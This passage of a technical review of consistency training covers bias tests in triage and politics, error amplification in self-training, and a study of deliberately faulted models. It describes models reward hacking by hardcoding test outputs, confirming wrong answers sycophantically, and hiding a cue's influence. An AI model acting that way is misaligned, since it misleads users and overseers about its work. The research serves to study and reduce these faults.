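*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is the largest comparison of the two in these tests. Young and Matthews gave five models 9,346 emergency cases based on hospital records and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Each case had a male and a female version, with a first name to match. They then repeated the test without name, gender or age. The table shows how often the two versions got different levels, and the ratio of cases where the woman was rated less urgent to cases where the man was.

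| Model | Levels differ after a swap | Woman less urgent, relative to man | Levels differ after deletion | Woman less urgent after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

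After deletion, the two versions of a case are the same text, so any remaining differences are random variation between runs. DeepSeek's ratings differed on identical text about as often as they did after a gender swap, so its 12% is weak evidence of gender bias. Nemotron's 43.8% is much higher, but it may be mostly noise. The direction of the changes is much better evidence. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10, and deletion removed the overall imbalance.

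The same pair's pain study, published later in 2026, shows that there isn't always a bias to train away. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on cases that stated or implied the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Rated pain differed by less than one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and an earlier part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Consistency training across patients wouldn't reduce the far larger differences between models, which gave the same reference patient the higher opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of replies.

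### When the detail matters

Medicine also has cases where the two versions should get different answers. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 cases unswapped because they involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate trouble, but it kept ordinary abdominal pain in the test. In a woman, that pain can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, an emergency that a man can't have, so some changes after a swap could be medically justified. But DeepSeek's changes mostly went in the opposite direction, and it rated women with abdominal pain less urgent 2.4 times as often as it did men.

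Deleting details also lowered the models' agreement with the urgency levels in the hospital records. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek's score fell from 0.54 to 0.45, while Gemini's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Part of the drop probably comes from removing age, which is relevant to how urgent a case is, so these figures don't show the effect of removing gender alone.

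Better accuracy with demographic details doesn't prove that a model uses them well. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), language models predicted patients' risks better when given these details, but the paper warns that the gain may come from unstable shortcuts about groups rather than evidence about the individual patient.

A developer therefore has to decide case by case. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives this job to a model that rewrites conversations in neutral language. The model is told to remove identity and status when they are incidental, but to keep them for questions about matters such as medical risk, discrimination, legal rights or accessibility. It is also told not to replace a user's opinion with the opposite one. This last rule makes sense when a single rewritten prompt is the reference, because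 the opposite opinion would push the answer the other way. A symmetric set can include both opinions because the target is the average across the set.

The equivalent precaution for swaps is to pair only cases where a clinician would give both patients the same answer, and to mix in cases where sex matters, whose targets come from the full prompt. Without those added cases, a student might learn to ignore sex everywhere, much as Garg's classifier did with identity words.

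### Political questions and two rewards

A political question has no neutral version to use instead, and swapping in the opposing ideology changes its subject. "Tell me how bad socialism is" and "Tell me how bad capitalism is" should get different facts, so the student can't reuse the answer to one prompt for the other. A developer can instead ask for similar effort and standards in both answers.

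Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use 50 such pairs in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, including Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They target what they call covert political bias, where a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and instead criticised particular laws and movements.

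To measure Sentiment Consistency, a judge model reads both replies and looks for uneven framing, such as caveats that appear on only one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates how directly and fully each reply does what the user asked, and the score is the average of those ratings. Despite its name, this score mainly measures how much help the model gives. A model that gave one side 100% help and the other 50% would score 75%, the same as a model that gave both sides 75%.

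Political Consistency Training (PCT) uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each goal. The helpfulness reward applies to prompts such as "Tell me how good X is", and runs from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a full answer. The balance reward applies to open prompts such as "Tell me about X". For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes one reply with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge then places the student's reply on a scale between these two anchors, and the reward is a score for balance multiplied by a score for substance:

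| Reply to "Tell me about X" | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken or useless | any | 0 | 0 |

Phan and colleagues argue that either goal is easy to meet alone. A model can be balanced by hedging on everything, and it can be helpful by writing whatever one-sided piece the user wants, with different rhetoric for each side. Existing models show both patterns. Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6% for sentiment and 24.4% for helpfulness, while Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 31.1% and 82.9%. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%.

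With about 500 prompts for each reward, PCT raised Qwen3-14B's score from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. The best commercial model in the main comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 did the scoring, but three other judges also found large gains. On a separate test of whether a model treats opposing political requests alike, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%.

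PCT also reduced bias outside politics. In forced choices between outcomes for different groups of people, the model's choices before PCT implied that it valued the lives of different races unequally, by an average factor of about 38 relative to white people. After PCT, the factor was about 3, which is still far from equal.

PCT takes its definition of balance from the anchors, not from the model's own clean answer as BCT does. Its training rewards never compare the student's replies to two paired prompts. If the left-wing anchor is mild and the right-wing one extreme, their midpoint leans right, and the student learns to treat that lean as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked for this before choosing Gemini. Gemini produced usable pairs for 97.6% of topics, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5, whose two versions were often hard to tell apart.

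Even with good anchors, the midpoint may be wrong. On a factual question, the evidence may favour one side, and a fair account of two politicians needn't praise them equally. Phan and colleagues say that their method concerns only the contested gap between the two framings and leaves points of consensus alone. They also acknowledge that the midpoint may not be the consensus position, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

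### A bias that every version shares

All these methods remove differences between versions of a question. If $f$ is the fair probability of an answer, $s$ a bias that every version shares and $v_k$ the extra bias of version $k$, then

$$p(y \mid x_k) = f + s + v_k$$

When the versions are balanced, the $v_k$ add up to zero and the average is $f + s$. In the judge example, $f$ is 50%, $s$ is the 10 points for length and $v_k$ is plus or minus 20 points, so the average is 60%. More orders or more training wouldn't reduce $s$, and we can't tell from the model's answers alone how the 60% divides between $f$ and $s$.

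After deletion, Gemini gave the two versions of an emergency case the same urgency level 99.5% of the time, but its level matched the hospital's in only 43% of cases. Even in the original test, it put 1.6% of cases in the most urgent category, compared with 16.8% in the hospital records. If it underrates a heart attack equally in men and women, swapping the patient's sex won't reveal the mistake.

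Finding a bias shared by every version of a question takes information from outside the set, such as human ratings, an answer key or what later happened to the patients. Sometimes adding a new version is enough. For example, someone who suspects that a judge favours long replies can pad the shorter reply without adding content and see whether the verdict changes. Averaging over versions with different lengths can then reduce the bias, but this requires someone to think of testing for it.

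## When the clean answer is already wrong

At best, consistency training brings a model's accuracy on cued prompts up to its accuracy on clean ones. Irpan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B answered 61% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, so a perfectly trained copy would get about 61% right whatever users suggested. It would get the other 39% wrong even when a user suggested the right answer, which might have corrected the model before training.

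Whether this trade is worth making depends on how the model compares with its users. Let $a$ be the model's clean accuracy, $r$ the share of users' suggestions that are right, and $h$ the chance that the model adopts a suggestion it would otherwise disagree with. Suppose that $h$ is the same for right and wrong suggestions, and that users' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Perfect training then changes accuracy on cued prompts by

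$$(1-r)\,a\,h - r\,(1-a)\,h = h\,(a-r)$$

The first term counts right answers that wrong suggestions would have spoiled, and the second counts wrong answers that right suggestions would have fixed. Training therefore helps only if the model alone is more accurate than its users. If the model is right 80% of the time, users are right 50% of the time and $h$ is 60%, training raises accuracy from 62% to 80%. With the same $h$, if the model is right 45% of the time and users 70%, training lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%.

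### Copying an error or amplifying it

Some ways of choosing targets also make errors more common, though using a single sample as each target only reproduces the model's existing error rate. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the wrong one in 60% of its samples. With single-sample targets, 60% of targets are wrong on average, and a student that matches them is also wrong 60% of the time.

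Now suppose the developer samples five answers and uses the most common one as the target. If $e$ is the model's error rate, the target is wrong whenever at least three of the five samples are:

$$10e^3(1-e)^2 + 5e^4(1-e) + e^5$$

At $e = 0.6$ this is 68%. If the student then becomes the teacher for another round, the error keeps growing, whereas a model that starts at 40% improves just as fast:

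| Round | One sample as target | Majority of five, from 60% | Majority of five, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 60% | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | 5% |

With two possible answers, the tipping point is 50%. With more, the right answer can win with a smaller share, such as 40% against three wrong answers at 20% each. This helps explain why voting often works. The tipping point applies to each question separately. If a model is wrong 40% of the time on half its questions and 60% of the time on the other half, three rounds of voting leave its average error at 50%. But the model now gives the same answer to a given question almost every time, so variation in its answers no longer shows which questions are hard for it.

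Ordinary BCT belongs in the copying column because it trains for one round on answers sampled from a fixed teacher. Consistent with this, BCT changed clean accuracy by less than two points in each of the five models that Irpan's group trained against sycophancy. Greedy decoding is closer to voting because it immediately makes the most likely answer the only one.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found a similar difference when models trained repeatedly on data that included their own output. Toxicity and repetition grew, but much less when the models sampled their text than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The paper also proves that the bias is more stable when the model is better calibrated and when people supply more of the labels.

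### When self-training corrects its own labels

Self-training sometimes produces a model more accurate than the labels it learned from. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens under certain conditions. The paper analyzes a classifier trained to fit the teacher's pseudo-labels and to give the same answer for an input and harmless edits of it.

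The main condition is called expansion. Two examples are neighbours if harmless edits can turn them into the same input, or nearly so. Take any small set $V$ of examples from one class, such as the cat photographs that the teacher mislabelled as dogs. If $P_i$ measures shares of class $i$ and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set of all neighbours of $V$, the class has expansion factor $c$ when

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

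When $c$ is large, the mislabelled cats have many correctly labelled cats as neighbours. The classifier can't fit both the wrong labels and the correct labels nearby while still answering consistently, and dropping the wrong labels increases the loss least.

The proof requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class, and $c$ to be greater than 3. The student's error is then at most

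$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{(teacher's error)} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of examples whose true class a supposedly harmless edit can change. At $c = 5$, the student makes at most half as many errors as the teacher, plus $2.5\mu$. As $c$ approaches 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

BCT doesn't fit these conditions well. The neighbours of a clean question are its cued versions, and BCT gives all of them the same target. If that target is wrong, it is wrong for the whole neighbourhood, and adding or removing a user's guess never leads to a different question with a correct target. In effect, the expansion factor is 1. A model may still connect related questions internally and correct some mistakes that way, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Sampling a separate target for each rewording of a question would add some of the missing disagreement between targets, but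 it can't correct a bias that all the versions share.

A classifier trained on its own labels tends to fit its mistakes and become more confident in them if nothing corrects the labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias. They reduced it in image classifiers by training on blends of two images and their labels, and by including a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the bias worsens as human labels become scarcer, and that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training improve the final result. A developer should therefore check the targets before the first round of training, when correcting them helps most.

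### Majority votes in language models

Recent work on reasoning models uses majority votes as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model answers a problem many times, and replies that agree with the most common answer earn a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to the probability $p_k$ of the majority answer after round $k$. If each round fully optimises the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, then

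$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether that answer is right or wrong. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He et al. prove that it reaches the same result as long as the majority answer doesn't change.

The result is different if the penalty always refers to the original model. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that, with this kind of reward, repeating the optimisation then gives the same probabilities as the first round. The answer in the example would rise to 80% and stay there. A right answer that started in the minority still becomes less likely, but only in the first round.

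He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on majority votes. At first it did as well on competition mathematics as a model trained on the true answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of these, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

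Training on wrong answers doesn't always hurt performance on other questions. When He and colleagues trained the model on each of six problems where its best-rewarded answers were mostly wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had got wrong. However, these were the two it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to fix.

The worst outcome is a model that gives the same answer to every question, which earns the highest possible reward for agreement (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel. In a multiple-choice test in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), another small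 model settled on the same letter for most of 64 questions. The damage may be limited to the final answer, since *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that collapse under majority voting in mathematics hardly affected scores on programming and general knowledge. Ordinary BCT avoids this shortcut because its targets are fixed and differ from question to question.

### Seven methods on 108 faulty models

A clean answer can also show bad conduct, such as flattery or cheating. Africa and Mani studied this by giving models faults on purpose. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, repeating the process with different random seeds for the smaller ones, and ended up with 108 faulty models. Each had one of four faults:

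- Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results and does no real work.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects that appears after training on a narrow one, in this case risky financial advice.
- The spurious correlation was a habit of rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance".
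- The sycophantic models had trained on about twenty problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it. They went on to confirm wrong answers too.

The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the faulty model labels new prompts and then trains on those labels. Self-confidence samples three replies and keeps the one with the highest per-token probability under the model. Diverse decoding generates three replies in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one when prompted to reason step by step or to reply in a structured format. Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft, and self-rewarding has it attach a score to its reply.

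The other two methods were ACT and a version of BCT. According to the paper's appendix, this version matched the teacher's token probabilities over the shared ending of the clean and cued prompts, whereas ordinary BCT trains on a sampled reply.

There were 602 runs. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control trained on one greedy answer to each prompt, without any selection.

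| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before consistency training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
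| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Control (greedy self-training) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs, and BCT did so in 19 of 20. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. With BCT, sycophancy rose by 10 points on average, but this result is much less certain because sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs, a split that could easily be chance.

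The large effects of ACT and BCT, including the fall in reward hacking and the rise in sycophancy, may partly reflect damage to the models. After these methods, the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. The paper's breakdown by model is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to cheat on a programming task or correct a user's arithmetic. The judge in the sycophancy test had to classify every reply as either agreeing or correcting, so a failure to correct could have counted as agreement.

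The results also depend on whether the model has had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Averaged over the five label-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects a model from this effect.

In the table, the label-generating methods raised sycophancy by about 4.1 points on average across the five smaller models. If the average weights each model equally, the base Llama model accounts for nearly all of that increase, and the average change in the other four is close to zero. These methods may therefore raise sycophancy substantially only in some models.

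At 70 billion parameters, one result reversed direction. The label-generating methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, but reduced emergent misalignment in all ten, by 22.2 points on average. Each setup ran only once at this size, so these results are exploratory.

### What selecting by score can explain

Africa and Mani first considered whether the faults change because a method selects the wrong replies. Let $S$ be the score a method gives a reply, such as its probability, and let $M$ be 1 if the reply shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of a fault at score $s$ is

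$$\eta(s) = \Pr(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

Their proposition covers any method that samples $k$ independent replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the selected reply is at least as likely to be faulty as an ordinary one, and increasing $k$ never lowers that risk. If $\eta$ never rises, the opposite holds. The best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection makes the labels more like high-scoring replies.

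For example, suppose half of a model's replies get a high score, and 60% of the high-scoring replies and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A single reply is then faulty 50% of the time, the highest-scoring of three 57.5%, and the highest-scoring of five about 59%. If both halves had a fault rate of 50%, the highest-scoring of $k$ replies would be faulty 50% of the time for any $k$.

To test this, the researchers sorted replies into ten groups by score. In most cases the fault rate differed by less than ten points between groups, and in one it ranged from 47% to 56%. Selecting by score should therefore make little difference, yet some faults changed a great deal. Selecting from more replies didn't reliably strengthen the effect either. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on self-rewarding labels, reward hacking fell by 22.0 points with one candidate per prompt and not at all with eight.

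Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the change to the labels as a whole. Low-temperature replies to new prompts, some with a score attached, differ from the model's usual output, so training on them shifts its behaviour. The control supports this for reward hacking, which fell by 7.1 points without any selection, a larger drop than three of the five label-generating methods produced.

They explain sycophancy differently. The control left it almost unchanged, so they argue that selecting or refining replies contributes to the rise. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the flat curves, and in direct comparisons only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did. That method drops questions on which the model's answer varies with the format, rather than choosing the best of several replies, so the model trains on the answers it gives most consistently.

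Using an independent reward model to select the replies didn't solve the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points.

None of this explains the results for BCT and ACT, which had the largest effects. These methods don't choose among candidates, so the proposition doesn't apply to them. Their results depend on how the model behaves on the clean prompt.

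### Why sycophancy fell in other studies

BCT reduced sycophancy for Chua's and Irpan's groups. Africa and Mani suggest that it worked because those models were ordinary assistants, whose clean answers were usually free of sycophancy, while their own models were already sycophantic and often gave sycophantic clean answers. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data to avoid training on faulty clean answers.

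In this explanation, a good clean answer must be free of the fault, but it need not be correct. Gemma 2 2B got 39% of clean questions wrong, but BCT still made it better at resisting wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B-it to make targets that were wrong on most of the training questions with a right cue, and the trained model still followed far fewer wrong suggestions. A wrong answer to a clean question can still teach a model to ignore users' suggestions, because the answer doesn't depend on them.

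The explanation is plausible, but it leaves unclear how a clean answer could be sycophantic when the clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the cued prompt adds the user's wrong answer of 14. Perhaps repeated training on twenty such examples had taught the models to open every reply with praise and confirmation. Counting how many clean answers opened this way would show whether this happened.

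Emergent misalignment fits the explanation better. The researchers created this fault by training the model on financial questions that included a sentence about accepting risk, then used the same questions without that sentence as clean prompts. The model's answers to the clean prompts were probably safer than its answers with the sentence included, so training on them should have reduced the fault, much as BCT removed the trigger in Gautam and Shah's experiment.

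### Do stable faults grow and brittle ones fade?

Africa and Mani also propose a more general rule, that consistency training should make a fault grow if it appears in the same form across samples and prompts, and fade if it appears erratically. Their sycophantic models nearly always used the same template of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models used many tricks, from guessing test cases to repeating a question to raise a count.

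A method that rewards agreement favours the most common single behaviour, which could explain why two faults with almost the same starting rate, 76% and 78%, moved in opposite directions. Suppose a model cheats on 76% of attempts, split evenly among ten tricks, and gives the same honest solution on the other 24%. Each trick accounts for only 7.6% of attempts, so the method would favour the honest solution. But if 78% of replies are the same flattering confirmation, it would favour the flattery.

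The direct evidence is weaker. To measure stability, the researchers compared the labels that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this measures how much two models differ, while the rule is about how much one model's behaviour varies. Replies about common divisors may also be more alike than programs because the task is narrower.

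The rise in reward hacking at 70 billion parameters could fit the rule if larger models cheat more coherently, as Africa and Mani suggest. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and a rule that can explain either a rise or a fall needs an independent measure of stability. A better test would be to sample many answers to each prompt before training and record how often each fault appears and in how many forms. If the rule is right, training will strengthen the fault on prompts where one form dominates and weaken it where none does. Until someone runs that test, the rule is a reasonable hypothesis, but developers can't rely on it to predict which faults will disappear.

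### Keeping errors out of the targets

The first safeguard is to audit the clean answers. If 180 answers in a random sample of 200 are correct, the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. If a sample of 300 answers contains no bad conduct, the true rate is probably below about 1%. The audit should report hard topics separately, because *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

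Filtering out bad targets works best with information from outside the model. He et al. point out that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a program can test a proposed integral numerically or run code. It is riskier to keep only answers on which the model's samples agree. In the two-answer example with a 60% error rate, five samples all agree on the wrong answer 7.8% of the time and on the right one 1.0% of the time. A filter that requires full agreement would drop most of the samples, and 88% of the targets it kept would be wrong.

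Ordinary BCT keeps the teacher fixed, which prevents errors from compounding. A developer who wants several rounds should test the model after each one on questions with known answers, and stop if accuracy falls while agreement rises. Small training sets also help. He and colleagues found that training on small sets avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. It notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

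Adding human labels can reverse the process. Suppose a developer has a batch of similar questions, all with a 60% error rate, and uses majority votes for most of the targets but correct labels for the rest. If the student learns equally from both, its error changes as follows:

| Share of correct labels | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
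| 10% | 60% | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| 20% | 60% | 55% | 47% | 35% |

In this example, a 10% share of labelled answers slows the growth of the error, while 20% makes the error shrink because it brings the error rate below one half, and voting then reduces errors. The share needed in practice depends on how much the labelled answers influence the model's answers to other questions.

If the audit finds the same behavioral fault in many of the clean answers, filtering those answers out may leave too few training targets. Africa and Mani recommend first correcting faults such as sycophancy with supervised training or human feedback, then applying consistency training. Before consistency training, the developer needs to audit a new set of clean answers from the corrected model, because the old ones still contain the fault.

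## Testing the trained model

Developers usually test consistency training by counting how often the model gives in to wrong suggestions, but most of the failures described so far don't show up in that count. A fuller plan is to run three models on the same new questions: the original, the trained model, and the control, which had the same training without the cues. The tests below start with those that take the least work and are the most decisive.

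1. **Clean accuracy.** Ask the questions without cues. A fall means that training damaged the model's knowledge or taught it mistakes from bad targets.
2. **Wrong cues.** Suggest a wrong option in the style used in training. If the model still follows it, the training hasn't worked.
3. **Correct cues.** Take questions that the model gets wrong unaided. Suggest the right option in one run and a different wrong option in another. If both suggestions lose the same influence, the model has learned to ignore users, not to judge what they say.
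4. **New cue types.** Try a planted earlier answer or an argument for a wrong option. This exposes a model that has learned to ignore only one kind of sentence.
5. **New positions.** Move the trained cue around the prompt, which exposes a fix that works only where the cue stood in training.
6. **Harmless requests that look harmful.** These expose over-refusal, and matter most after jailbreak training.
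7. **Mentions of the cue.** Among answers that the cue changed, count how many mention it. A fall suggests that the model has learned to stay silent about a cue that still sways it.
8. **General ability.** Test mathematics, science and instruction-following to find damage outside the trained task.

### Reading the answers correctly

A quick way to score a multiple-choice test is to take the most probable letter for the model's first token. Gupta and colleagues compared this with the answers the models wrote. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods gave different answers on 6.9% of test prompts for the original model, 11.6% after ACT and 19.7% after BCT. Llama often writes "(B)", and the scoring program had ignored the single token that combines the bracket and letter. The error was larger for the trained models, which made BCT appear to increase the influence of untrained cues. Scoring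 written answers is the safest choice, and the researchers switched to it for their main test.

Written answers can also be recorded incorrectly. When a prompt contained worked examples, the models often answered the examples before the real question, and the program recorded the first answer it found. Correcting this lowered the average measured rate at which the original Gemma-2-2B-it followed untrained cues from 59.6% to 54.6%.

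Another error came from how the team stored the trained models. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that many developers later merge into the main weights. Merging rounds the numbers and can erase part of a small update. It changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than the tolerance the team had set in advance, and it weakened the effect of rate matching. Developers should therefore test the model in the exact form that users will receive.

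A model that prefers one answer letter can also appear to resist wrong suggestions. If it favours D, many of the questions it gets right are ones where D is correct, and it keeps answering D whatever the user suggests. Gemma had this preference after rate matching. For cues placed just after the options, its tendency to follow wrong suggestions seemed to have fallen by 54%. The reduction was only 18% when Gupta's group counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter Gemma preferred. Listing how often a model picks each letter on clean prompts takes a minute and shows whether this stricter count is necessary.

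### Counting changes question by question

The biased reasoning rate is a difference between two averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* describes an extreme case in which a model switches towards the cue on half the questions and away from it on the other half. The biased reasoning rate is then zero, even though the cue changed every answer.

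The paper therefore counts switches on each question. Let $b(x)$ be 1 if the model picks the named option with the cue and 0 otherwise, and let $u(x)$ be the same for the clean prompt. Over $N$ questions,

$$S_{\text{towards}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max(0,\, b(x)-u(x)), \qquad S_{\text{away}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max(0,\, u(x)-b(x))$$

The total switch rate is $S_{\text{towards}} + S_{\text{away}}$, and the net shift is $S_{\text{towards}} - S_{\text{away}}$. Neither includes a switch from A to C when the cue names B. The invariance rate, which Han and colleagues report, does include it, because it is the chance that the model gives the same answer to both prompts:

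$$\text{invariance} = \Pr(\text{answer to } (x,c) = \text{answer to } x)$$

Suppose that on 100 questions a model switches to the named option 12 times, away from it 10 times, and between other options 8 times. The net shift is 2%, the total switch rate is 22%, and the invariance rate is 70%. Reporting only the net shift would make the cue seem to have almost no effect.

Han's sycophancy experiment had a similar result. BCT lowered Qwen3-8B's biased reasoning rate from 10.3% to 6.6%, but the invariance rate only rose from 84.3% to 84.6%. The model picked the user's option less often, but adding the user's remark changed about as many answers as before. On-policy consistency training lowered the biased reasoning rate to 2.5% and raised the invariance rate to 89.5%.

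Switch rates count random variation as switching. If a model answers A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% whether or not the cue is present, two sampled answers agree only $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 54\%$ of the time. The model would also switch towards B on 16% of attempts and away from B on another 16%, although the cue has no effect. The disagreement between two runs of the clean prompt can serve as a baseline for this noise. Sampling near temperature 0 removes most of the noise but can hide real effects, since a cue that raises B from 10% to 40% may leave A as the most likely answer. Drawing twenty or so answers to each prompt and comparing the rates avoids both problems but takes more compute.

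The away rate should also include correct cues, because a model that has learned to oppose users abandons right answers when users suggest them.

### What the control changes

In Chua and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5% after BCT. The control scored 61.1%, so further training in general caused the small loss, not the cues. Without the control, someone might have spent time redesigning the cues to fix the loss.

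The control matters even more when it moves a long way. These are the rates at which Gupta's models followed wrong cues of the trained type:

| Model | Original | Control | BCT | BCT's gain over the original | BCT's gain over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 49.0% | 23.7% | 11.6% | 37.4 points | 12.1 points |
| Llama | 55.5% | 59.2% | 35.0% | 20.5 points | 24.2 points |

BCT looks much more effective on Gemma than on Llama when the trained models are compared with the originals. But the cued prompts contributed about twice as much on Llama as on Gemma when the trained models are compared with the controls. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the comparison with the original. The comparison with the control shows whether the cued prompts were worth including.

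Each model also needs several training runs, because differences of a few points can come from the random order of the data.

### New kinds of cue and new positions

An average over several cue types can mislead in the same way as an average over questions. Gupta's Llama followed untrained cues 42.1% of the time before BCT and 42.1% afterwards, which looks like no effect. The separate results are very different:

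| Untrained cue | Original Llama | After BCT |
|---|---|---|
| A planted earlier answer | 75.1% | 58.0% |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| Examples with wrong answers | 42.6% | 35.8% |
| Examples marked with black squares | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| An argument for a wrong option | 50.9% | 74.3% |

The changes for the two kinds of example could be due to chance, but the others are real. BCT made Llama much easier to mislead with an argument, which a developer whose users often argue with the model would want to know before release. Researchers should also define "held-out" in their test reports, since some use it for new questions with cues from training and others for new kinds of cue.

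Moving the trained cue had an even larger effect in Gupta's tests. The next table shows how much training reduced each model's tendency to follow wrong cues. A negative figure means training made the model worse.

| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
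| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
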